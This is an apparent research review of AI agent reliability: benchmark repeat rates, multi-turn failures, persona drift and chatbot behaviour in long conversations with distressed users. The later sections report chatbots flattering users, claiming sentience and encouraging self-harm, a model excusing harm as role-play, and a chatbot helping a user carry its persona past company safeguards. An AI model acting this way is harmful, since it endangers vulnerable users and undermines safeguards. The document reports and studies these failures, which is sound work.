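Sierra's later and harder test, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), simulates a bank whose rules are spread across 698 documents. A task requires about 19 of them on average, and some tools appear only in the documents, so an agent has to find the right page before it can use them. For example, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card require cancelling it. Even when agents received all the relevant documents at the start, the best agent passed only about 40% of the tasks on a single attempt.

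When models had to search for themselves, GPT-5.2 had the highest success rate on a single attempt, at 25.5%. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026) reports that it succeeded on all four attempts (pass^4) only 9.3% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% on a single attempt and 20.6% on pass^4. GPT-5.5 also made less than half as many searches per task.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) includes a newer model and many more repeats. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks in business software, and each model attempted every task 20 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 58% of the time on average and had a pass^20 of 47%. It ranked fifth on average success but second on pass^20, so a company choosing a model for work that nobody checks would have ranked it too low if it had used the average.

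| Test | Model | Average success | Attempts in a row (*k*) | pass^k if all tasks were equally hard | Measured pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, shop | GPT-4o | 61% | 8 | 2% | under 25% |
| τ²-bench | GPT-5.2 | 86% | 3 | 64% | 76% |
| τ²-bench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 3 | 73% | 82% |
| Simulated bank | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 4 | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| Simulated bank | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 4 | 2% | 20.6% |
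| Thinkingbox | GPT-5.2 | 46% | 20 | under 0.01% | 12% |
| Thinkingbox | GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 20 | under 0.01% | 47% |

These rows come from different tests with different numbers of attempts, so only rows for the same test are comparable. The Thinkingbox figures use a more generous estimate, (*c*/*n*)ᵏ. A task that a model passes 19 times out of 20 adds nothing to pass^20 under the usual formula, but counts as 36% of a success under this one. GPT-5.2 passed 44 of the 507 tasks on all 20 attempts, so its pass^20 is 9% under the usual formula and 12% under the Thinkingbox one.

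Some of the inconsistency that these benchmarks record comes from faulty tasks. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated τ-bench into Japanese for *J-tau* and found that about 10% of the airline and shop tasks were invalid, even after earlier rounds of correction. In some, the customer's instructions didn't say which of several payment cards to use, so the agent had to guess, and no agent could match the answer key consistently.

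GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on six of the airline tasks rose from 28% to 78% after the tasks were repaired. The repaired tasks were in Japanese and the originals in English, but the change of language doesn't explain the rise, because the model's score fell on the airline tasks that weren't repaired.

Yano and colleagues also found a fault in τ-bench that inflated scores. The benchmark treated empty replies as technical errors and, if they persisted, left those runs out of the average. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 93% on the airline tasks under that rule and 29% once empty replies counted as failures. The correction changed the strongest models' scores by only a few points.

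### The same request in other words

Removing all randomness from a system would guarantee the same answer only when the text is identical. People paraphrase, mistype, write in dialect, lose their tempers and mention irrelevant details. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to such changes by dividing accuracy on reworded requests by accuracy on the originals, capping the result at 1. They count translation as rewording.

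*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested rewording on 20 simple tasks, such as booking a meeting or finding the cheapest flight. Light rewording used synonyms, changed date formats and reordered the customer's conditions. Medium rewording added paraphrases, irrelevant details and customers who corrected themselves partway through. With medium rewording, Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1%, and GPT-4o's from 95% to 88.8%.

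That is 14 more failures in 160 runs for Gemini and 10 more for GPT-4o. The drop was steepest with the light changes, which one might have expected to matter least. Gupta applied the changes in bundles, so the results can't show whether synonyms, dates or word order caused the drop. Both models were also old by 2026, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

In their replication of the Mount Sinai study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran a similar test on medical advice. Rewriting the cases in a patient's own style barely changed overall accuracy in free text, but under-triage rose on the four emergency cases.

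In the Mount Sinai study, added details changed the answers more than style did. Mentioning a friend's reassurance shifted some of the borderline answers, and adding test results to a message about suicide made the crisis banner disappear. These results come from different measures and systems, so any ranking is tentative. For medical questions, though, the details the father includes seem to matter more than his phrasing. If he adds that his mother-in-law thinks the girl is fine, he may get a less urgent answer about the same fever.

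There is less evidence on the effect of a customer's mood. Sierra reviewed runs of the simulated bank and noticed that GPT-5.5 searched again for the right escalation procedure when customers grew frustrated, while weaker models kept to their original plan and stopped searching. Sierra does not report separate success rates for calm and frustrated customers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

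Changing the language can lower a model's score a lot or not at all, depending on the model. On the airline tasks that Yano and colleagues had not needed to repair, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% in English and 85% in Japanese. On phone support, it scored higher in Japanese (91%) than in English (85%), and the open model GLM-5.2 scored 98% in both. On the shop tasks, Kimi-K3 fell from 84% in English to 48% in Japanese. At least part of that drop occurred because an instruction about output format in the test's prompt led the model to send customers lines of code instead of sentences.

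*τ-Multilingual* (2026) found that AI systems handled spoken calls about as well in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi as in English, but did worse in Korean and Mandarin. Causes included failures to confirm the caller's identity and to handle details such as names. All the callers were simulated, and each system attempted each task only once or twice.

### When the tools fail

An agent's tools can also fail, even when the request is clear. ReliabilityBench tests for this by deliberately breaking some of the tools' responses. A lookup may time out, return only part of the data, or be rejected because the agent has exceeded a rate limit, which is the number of requests allowed in a given period.

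Agents passed 79 of 80 runs with time-outs, 77 with a mixture of faults and 75 with rate limits. Some of the rate-limit failures came from agents that gave up instead of waiting and trying again. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but the two-run difference from the mixture could easily be chance. Combining faults with rewording had a clearer effect, lowering Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 84%.

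Gupta suggests that a company whose agent scores 90% on a benchmark should expect 70–80% in production. A test of 20 simple tasks can't establish this as a general rule, though it may be right for some products. The size of the drop depends on how often a company's tools fail and on whether its software retries failed requests before passing the error to the model, which is ordinary engineering and doesn't require a better model.

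### Harmless and useful variation

Much variation does no harm. Two replies can tell the father to take his daughter to hospital in different words. An agent can look up the order before or after asking for the customer's postcode and still issue the same refund. Someone who wants ideas for a wedding speech would be annoyed to get the same five each time. For creative work, Rabanser and colleagues therefore let evaluators leave out their measure of whether an agent takes the same steps each time. They keep it for regulated work, because a process that changes between runs is harder to audit.

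Variation between attempts is useful when something can check the results. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the Thinkingbox tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 18% on every attempt (pass^20). With a dependable check, a company could run the model several times and keep a good result. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of office work in several languages, found that many failures by mid-ranking agents were intermittent errors that repeated attempts with a check could catch. The best agents gained no further benefit from this technique.

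In customer service, a request can seldom be repeated from the same starting point. If an AI agent cancels the wrong booking, it has already changed the database, and a second attempt has to begin with that booking cancelled. Questions are easier to repeat than actions. A user who asks for advice again in a new chat and gets the opposite answer at least learns not to rely on either one.

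## Requests that arrive in pieces over several messages

People often send a chatbot an underspecified request, one that lacks information the system needs to answer correctly, and add the missing information later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse models do when that information arrives over several messages. It cites an earlier study in which people hired to put complete test questions to a chatbot included all the information only 34% of the time.

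### Cutting a complete task into pieces

Laban and colleagues, in a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, split each of 600 tasks from existing benchmarks into short pieces. In one maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the facts one by one. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will answer three hours.

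A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the request in each message. The conversation ended when the model being tested answered correctly or the user had no pieces left, so a model could give several wrong answers and still pass.

The tasks involved writing short programs, querying a database, issuing commands to other software, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each task in each of three ways, producing more than 200,000 conversations. When they put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models kept 95% of their score on the original task, so splitting the task had little effect by itself. When the pieces came one per turn, the models lost 39% of their score on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the strongest models in the test, lost about the same share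 as the small models.

Cutting tasks into as many pieces as possible is a harsher test than most real conversations. But on a subset of 31 tasks, two models became much less reliable even when the researchers cut each task into only two pieces.

Translation was an exception. Scores hardly changed when the user supplied a German text two sentences at a time, because each new sentence added to the translation without altering what was already done. Models had trouble when a later message changed what the whole answer should be.

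### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues split the loss into two parts, aptitude and unreliability, using the ten scores that a model gets on the same task. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of those scores, roughly what the model achieves when a conversation goes well. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, which is the gap in scores between a good conversation and a bad one. They averaged both measures over all tasks.

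Laban and colleagues found that when a request was split across several messages, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. In these conversations, the average gap between a model's good and bad runs at the same task was about 50 points out of 100. They conclude that models mostly become less reliable rather than less capable.

The definitions account for part of that result. Four of the six kinds of task are marked pass or fail, and on these, anything from two to eight successes in ten attempts gives a score of 100 for both aptitude and unreliability. A model that drops from ten successes in ten to two has lost no aptitude by this measure. The small fall in aptitude means only that models can usually still solve a task on some attempts.

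Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability was only 2.8 points when it received the whole task at once. When the task arrived over several messages, its unreliability was still about 30 points, even with the simulated user's temperature set to zero.

### A refund request, one message at a time

Suppose a shop refunds what the buyer paid, charges $5 if it has to collect the parcel, and refunds gifts as store credit. A customer writes that she wants to return a jacket priced at $80. She hasn't said what anyone paid for it, how she will send it back or who bought it. Instead of asking, the system replies that she will get $75 on her card, which assumes that she bought the jacket herself, paid full price and wants it collected.

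In her second message she mentions that the jacket was 25% off. The buyer therefore paid $60, so the system corrects the refund to $55. In her third message she offers to bring the jacket to the shop, which removes the fee, so the system raises the refund to $60. Then she adds that the jacket was a present from her sister. The amount stays the same, and the system confirms that $60 will go to her card.

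The right answer is $60 in store credit. The system introduced the card in its first reply, though the customer never mentioned one, and then treated it as settled.

Laban and colleagues found the same pattern in their logs. Models that first offered a full answer in the opening fifth of a conversation averaged 31 out of 100 on coding and maths tasks, while those that waited until the final fifth averaged 64. This doesn't prove that waiting helps, since the tasks on which models wait may differ in other ways.

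An experiment gives better evidence that a model's earlier replies hurt its performance. The researchers added a last message to each conversation, restating every piece of the request. GPT-4o then scored 76.6 on average across four kinds of task, compared with 90.9 when it received the same list with no earlier conversation. The facts in the last message were the same, so most of the 14-point difference must come from the earlier conversation.

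Models also tended to patch old answers instead of starting again. Even the correct programs they wrote in conversations were 27% longer than those they wrote from a single message. They made the least use of information from the middle of a conversation. In the summarising task, where each message brought new documents, 20% of the citations after eight turns were to documents from the latest message, compared with 8% for the second or third. The discount in the refund conversation also comes in the middle.

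### Newer models and changes of mind

The 2025 study used models that are now old, but the problem persists. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) found substantial drops in performance across model families when users revealed, revised or redirected what they wanted during a conversation. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted 414 of the original tasks for a benchmark called Intent-Eval. Eight models averaged 91.7% when they received the whole task in one message and 55.4% when it came in pieces. This table gives the percentage correct for six of them, first with the task in one message and then with it spread over several.

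| Model | Coding | Maths | Database | Commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 95 → 77 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 95 → 65 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98 → 95 | 98 → 56 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 95 → 81 | 98 → 74 | 93 → 43 | 96 → 49 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92 → 76 | 97 → 70 | 93 → 42 | 98 → 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 → 25 | 76 → 34 | 79 → 22 | 93 → 56 |

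Chen and colleagues also had the user interrupt the task. Two clarifying questions from the user, which did not change the task, lowered the average from 55.4% to 51.0%. The average was 49.9% when the user proposed a change and accepted it, and 47.4% when the user proposed the same change and then withdrew it, even though withdrawing it restored the original task.

In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny $0.50, and each completes 20. The user suggested $0.90 for Jairus, then rejected it. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered that Jairus earns $8 more than Jenny, instead of $6. Across ten models, when a model failed a task it had got right without the interruption, the rejected detail appeared in 60% of the wrong answers. A customer who asks about swapping a jacket for a larger size, then tells the system to forget it, risks having the system make the swap anyway.

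Some of this confusion occurs even without a conversation. When the original task, the proposal and the rejection all came in one message, accuracy was 84.2%, still more than seven points below the plain version.

Coding is the clear exception. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost only three points on it when the task came in pieces, and neither fell below 85% when the user interrupted. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers' recent work on coding assistants may be the reason. If so, that work hasn't helped every model equally, since Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 88% to 58% on coding when the user asked the two clarifying questions.

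The changes in these coding tasks were also easy, since the user only asked for a different function name. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) reports on harder changes, such as handling new kinds of input. Over eight turns, between 40% and 73% of programs, depending on the model, lost some behaviour that had worked earlier. That study tested older models, including GPT-4o, so it's unclear how much the newer ones have improved on such changes.

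### How much of the drop comes from the test

Something other than the models' ability is probably limiting the conversation scores for database and command tasks in Intent-Eval. Five of the eight models answered either 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks correctly in conversation, or about 42%. These five range from a fairly small open model to Claude Sonnet 5, and their coding scores are far apart. On commands, Llama 3.1 8B has the highest score of all eight in conversation, though it is the weakest model when the task comes in one message.

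For commands, the likely cause is how the test is scored. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) points out that the original test reads only the model's last message. If a user wants the areas of three gardens and describes them one at a time, a model may issue the first command early and not repeat it in its last message, so the test counts it as missing. Intent-Eval also scores only the final reply. In real customer service, a system that repeated all its earlier commands in its last message might pay a refund twice.

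The database scores are harder to explain. The simulated user garbled requests far too rarely to account for them. Chen and colleagues checked 2,317 messages that each carried a piece of a task and found that 98.6% conveyed it properly. The 33 faulty messages could have spoiled at most 33 of the 500 conversations they inspected.

*Agentic Context Management* reports GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on all 107 database tasks. The model got 56.1% right in conversation and 63.6% when the researchers joined the user's messages into one, so most of its errors remained without the back-and-forth. Accuracy rose to 75.7% when a second model first rewrote the messages as a clean statement of the task. This suggests that the wording of the messages matters here at least as much as the back-and-forth.

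The overall drop in Intent-Eval therefore probably exaggerates what current models lose. On coding and maths alone, where scores don't bunch together, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost between 11 and 22 points. Laban and colleagues argue that the bias is towards understating the loss, because their simulated users, unlike some real ones, always supplied every fact in the end and never gave up. Both the marking fault and the simulated users' persistence could bias the results, and nobody has measured which has the larger effect.

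Scores also decline on real questions from patients. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses threads in which patients asked follow-up questions, and a language model graded the answers. GPT-5 averaged 75.2 on the first question and 59.0 on the third. These threads have no single-message version for comparison, so some of the decline may be because follow-up questions are harder.

### Looking things up from half a question

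Many company chatbots search a set of documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a customer spreads a request over several messages, the search can go wrong as well as the model's answer. If the latest message is "it was from the sale", a search on those words alone may return a page about upcoming sales.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested how systems handle requests that arrive in pieces. They simulated 1.5 million conversations using ten models, seven search methods and 750 questions that each require several facts. One clue describes a show as created by whoever voices Glenn Quagmire, so the system has to identify the actor before it can find the show. Answer quality fell by 11.7% when the system searched with all of the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest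 one. Unreliability rose by 47%.

The loss had two causes. With some search methods, rewording the question brought back worse documents even when all the clues came in one message. Handa and Azad call this being "lost in translation". With others, the system found the right documents over the conversation, but the model failed to combine them. The search method that scored highest on complete questions lost the most points in conversation, so a company that chose it for that score would not see this weakness.

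These losses look much smaller than the 39% in the original study, but the figures aren't comparable because the tasks differ. Handa and Azad's systems had to find a short factual answer, while most of the original tasks required longer output, such as a program, a database query or a summary.

### Knowing what to ask

A system could avoid guessing by asking the customer how she got the jacket. To do that, it has to detect missing information, choose the right question and keep asking until it has enough.

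Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, built 5,251 problems in which the missing facts are known exactly. In a simple version, the model is told that an animal can swim, so the animal could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. If it's a shark, asking whether it has gills is enough to identify it. If it's a penguin, the model must also ask whether it lays eggs and has feathers. The number of facts needed in the worst case, here three, measures how underspecified the problem is.

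Models usually recognised that something was missing but underestimated how much. On logic problems with two missing facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. They often stopped asking too soon, and telling them how many facts were missing barely improved their choice of questions. They solved the same problems when the researchers gave them the missing facts, so they had trouble asking for the facts rather than reasoning with them.

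The order of questions mattered too. Some problems came from clinical guidelines, where one finding determines the next question. Models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate even when they collected every fact. If the father of the feverish child must first answer several questions about her food and sleep, he may give up before he is asked her age.

Ordinary scores can hide these failures, because a model may guess correctly without asking for the missing information. Huang and colleagues cite an older medical benchmark on which a mid-sized model got 60–70% of cases right from the incomplete opening information alone.

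Asking questions at better times doesn't guarantee a better result either. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to use a model's internal activity to flag requests that were still incomplete. After each flag, the model asked a question and a simulated user answered it. Between 74% and 88% of the flags came at the right time, compared with 54–58% of random flags. But across four small models, the method did not reliably beat letting the model answer as usual. Even a detector with perfect timing would have added no more than eight percentage points. Most of the remaining failures came from how the models used the answers they received.

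### Restating, erasing and training

The simplest remedy is to put everything into one message. Laban and colleagues recommend that a user whose conversation has gone wrong ask the system to consolidate everything they have said, then paste the result into a new chat. In their tests, a complete list in a fresh conversation restored nearly all of the lost performance. The user still has to know which facts belong on the list, and someone returning a jacket has no reason to think it matters who paid.

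Restating the facts within the same conversation helps less. GPT-4o scored 93.0 on the original tasks and 59.1 in conversation. A recap at the end raised the conversational score to 76.6, recovering about half of the loss. Repeating all the earlier facts in every message is more practical, because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last, but it raised the score only to 65.3. Handa and Azad found, however, that such repetition almost closed the gap for some document-search systems.

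A company can also have its software remove the model's earlier replies, so that old guesses can't influence new ones. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that this partly restored performance on the cut-up maths problems. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took nearly 3,000 finished conversations from five models, replaced each earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last reply again. On pass-or-fail tasks, 51% of the failures became successes, but 15% of the successes became failures. Because successes had outnumbered failures to begin with, the average score across all tasks rose by only about three points.

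The effect also depended on the task. Scores rose by 22 points on commands and fell by 13 on coding, where the earlier replies contained useful work. Some of the gain on commands may again come from how the answers were marked, because a model that can no longer see its earlier commands has to write them all out in its last message.

*Agentic Context Management* describes a more careful method. A second model reads only the user's messages, writes down what the user wants, and uses that statement to check the first model's work and rebuild the conversation. This raised the database score to 75.7% and coding accuracy from 83% to 92%. When the second model could also see the first model's replies while writing the statement, it picked up the same mistakes, and most of the benefit disappeared.

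Neither method suits customer service in its current form. On simulated phone-support calls, removing the system's replies also removed the results of every lookup it had made, and all three models tested scored zero. The careful method avoided this failure but did no better than leaving the conversation unchanged.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) also uses a second model, which turns vague messages into full instructions before the first model sees them. The paper treats the problem as a breakdown in communication between user and model, not a lack of ability. If so, training should help models do better without a second model, and several groups have tried it. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) rewards a model for answering correctly and for holding back when it can't answer yet. *Found in Conversation* (2026)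 has models learn from their own performance on complete requests.

Chen and colleagues built on that second idea. They gave each model full conversations and trained it to match the answers of a frozen copy of itself, which was given the complete, current task in a single message. Average accuracy for four small models rose from 40.3% to 51.1%, and the largest gain was 21 points, on commands. Ordinary training on the copy's correct answers raised the average to 47.4%. When the user had proposed a change and withdrawn it, the new method did no better than ordinary training, and the models still failed about six times in ten.

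## Behaviour in long conversations

A chatbot can give a wrong answer within a few messages, but its behaviour can change in more serious ways over the hundreds of messages that some people exchange with it. It may start to support a belief that it questioned at first, or stop recommending help that it recommended an hour earlier.

A model can answer the same question differently at message 200 than at message 1, because the software normally feeds the whole conversation so far back into the model for every reply. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same throughout the conversation.

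### How a growing conversation changes the replies

A deployed system usually starts with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user doesn't see. An airline might use it to forbid the model from promising a refund before looking up the booking. The model uses a calculation called attention to give each earlier token a share of influence over the next one. The shares add up to 100%, so each new message can reduce the prompt's share.

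In long conversations, a model can gradually stop following its opening instructions, which is called instruction drift. One proposed cause is that the opening prompt receives a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. If attention were spread evenly, a 500-token prompt would receive half of it when the conversation reached 1,000 tokens and 1% at 50,000. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) describes this decline and reports an experiment that supports it as the cause of instruction drift.

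*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) tracked how much attention one small component of LLaMA2-7B, an early open model, gave to the system prompt during 12 conversations. That attention dropped sharply between turns and stayed roughly level within each turn. The study also found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds of conversation. LLaMA2-7B could hold only 4,096 tokens, far fewer than current models, so the eight-round figure is mainly of historical interest. But the problem did not end with that generation of models. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites newer work by Robinette and colleagues, who found that several kinds of model followed instructions less well as conversations grew.

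As a conversation grows longer, it also contains more of the model's own replies. A language model first learns to continue text in the same style, so forty affectionate replies make another more likely. Developers then train the model to act as a helpful assistant, but the earlier replies can work against that training.

Users also add pressure. Suppose the father of the feverish child answers each warning by insisting that she seems fine. Each repetition adds text in favour of waiting until morning. Models also tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users or flattering them. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made this so pronounced that OpenAI withdrew it. Even ordinary discussion can shift a model's answers. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which ten rounds of discussion substantially changed models' responses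 to questions such as a moral dilemma.

Starting a new chat normally clears all of this, but memory features can bring some of it back. If a system has stored a note that it and the user are partners in a great discovery, the next conversation starts from that idea. Some people carry context over by hand. Moore and colleagues describe a user who asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into several new conversations, revising it along the way.

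### Drift away from the assistant persona

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which involved researchers at Anthropic, looked for drift inside three open models. The team told each model to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing. They subtracted the average activations for these characters from the average for the model's normal behaviour. The difference is a direction in the model's activation space, and a reply's position along it indicates how close the model is to its usual assistant role.

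Next, a stronger model played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it when the user talked through emotional problems or pressed them about AI consciousness.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a reply's position was related to harm. They had a model play a character for one turn and then asked it a harmful question. The further its first reply was from the assistant end, the more often it gave a harmful answer to that question (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The character also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end but the demon was more harmful.

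The models drifted mostly because the user's messages changed, for example to painful disclosures or demands to know what being an AI feels like, rather than simply because the conversation grew longer. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in a reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Practical questions reversed the drift. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B played a broker of illegal financial information, but after several requests for ordinary explanations, it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

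In real use, the user's messages partly respond to the model's, so the user and the model can each push the other further. Lu and colleagues describe a conversation in which Qwen first hedged about whether it was conscious. The user kept rejecting the hedges, then mentioned that relatives were worried. By then, Qwen was replying that the user was not losing touch with reality and had become a pioneer.

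A person or another model played the user in all of these conversations. The three models tested were much weaker than those in leading products, and none used the step-by-step reasoning that many current systems use. The results show how drift can happen, but not how often it happens in ChatGPT or Gemini.

### Chat logs from people who reported harm

Moore and colleagues studied delusional spirals using chat logs from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled every message for 28 kinds of content, such as a user's suicidal thoughts or a chatbot's claim to have feelings. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the researchers' majority judgement 77.9% of the time.

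In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. In 21.2%, it claimed or implied that it was sentient. The researchers manually checked every message labelled as suicidal and confirmed 69. Within the next three messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

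Even in this group, the median length of the 4,761 conversations was only 14 messages. The average was about 82, so a minority of very long conversations must account for much of all messages sent. The rest of a conversation was on average more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

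These are correlations, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge. Romantic messages might keep people talking, or people who are already attached might write such messages and talk for longer. Everyone in the study had reported harm, so there was no comparison group of people who talked to a chatbot just as much without being harmed. The researchers also had no diagnoses or medical outcomes. The logs show that chatbots sent these messages to people in distress, but not whether the messages caused the distress or whether longer conversations caused the messages.

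### Newer models in the same conversations

Researchers can test the second of those questions by changing the length of a conversation while leaving its last part alone. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) did this in *DelusionEval*, using logs from 18 people in the same collection. They chose 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, in which a chatbot had behaved in ways linked to delusions. After each user message, they asked a different model to write the next reply. They scored that reply, discarded it and continued with the original transcript.

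This table gives the share of replies that showed each kind of behaviour.

| Source of the replies | Delusional content | Romantic or companion-like | Helping with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 7.1% | 0.0% |

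These rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers picked the conversations for their bad replies. This selection also explains part of the gap between the first row and the third. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, and a second attempt at a question chosen for its bad answer will usually look better. The original chatbot may also have had a system prompt and stored memories that the rerun lacked. The rerun is therefore the better baseline for GPT-5.4, which still produced less than a third as much delusional content.

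Newer or larger models did not always behave better. GPT-4 Turbo produced delusional content at a lower rate (32.3%) than the newer GPT-4o, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote romantic or companion-like replies more often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% against 13.6%). A model could also do well on one measure and poorly on another. Qwen3.5-9B produced little delusional content but discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

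Moore and colleagues found that the larger Qwen model, which writes out its reasoning before it replies, often excused a harmful reply by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play. In one case it reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense but was alive within the story, though the user may not have thought of the conversation as a story.

To measure the effect of length, the researchers restored earlier messages from the same conversation before each excerpt. With 350 messages restored, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Only excerpts from late in long conversations have 350 earlier messages, so some of that rise could reflect which conversations qualified. To address this, the paper also plots results for a uniform sample.

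A separate analysis controlled for how often the chatbot had shown the behaviour earlier in the conversation. Each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional content by about four percentage points and the rate of romantic or companion-like replies by about six, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about four. Sycophancy showed no clear change. The evidence that protective replies become rarer is therefore stronger than the evidence that sycophancy keeps growing.

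This is stronger evidence about conversation length than the logs provide, but it comes from a small and unusual group. The method also makes each model continue from another model's replies. With GPT-5.4's own replies, a conversation might never have reached that point, in which case the replay exaggerates its failures. The replay could also miss failures, since a user who got a slightly worse reply from GPT-5.4 might have taken the conversation further than the replay can show.

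### OpenAI's safeguards and the Raine case

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later write something that the safeguards should have prevented. The statement gave no figures for how often this happened.

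On the same day, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. OpenAI's statement, which included the admission about long conversations, referred to recent cases of people in crisis but did not name Adam, so it should not be read as an admission about his death.

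The case is still undecided. At the end of January 2026 a judge grouped it with 12 similar suits so that one court could handle the questions they share (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In August the court appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In October eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI over a wider range of complaints (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). In November the families still did not know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*).

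OpenAI has since published better results. It reported that GPT-5, after an update in October 2025, was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported further gains in simulated cases where the danger became clear only gradually. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

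OpenAI did not publish the rates behind those percentages, but a rate cannot exceed 100%, so one that rose by half must have started at two-thirds or lower. If OpenAI meant percentage points, it started at 50% or lower. Either way, ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in at most two-thirds of these suicide and self-harm tests before the update. That is hard to reconcile with a reliability above 95% seven months earlier unless the May tests were much harder, and OpenAI did design them around challenging cases. Neither number is an estimate of how ChatGPT performs in people's real long conversations.

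### Ways to limit drift

Starting a new chat fixes a muddled refund request, but in a crisis it can remove a warning the system needs. If a user wrote on Monday that he wanted to die and asks a harmless-sounding question in a new chat on Tuesday, a system with access only to Tuesday's chat can't take Monday's message into account.

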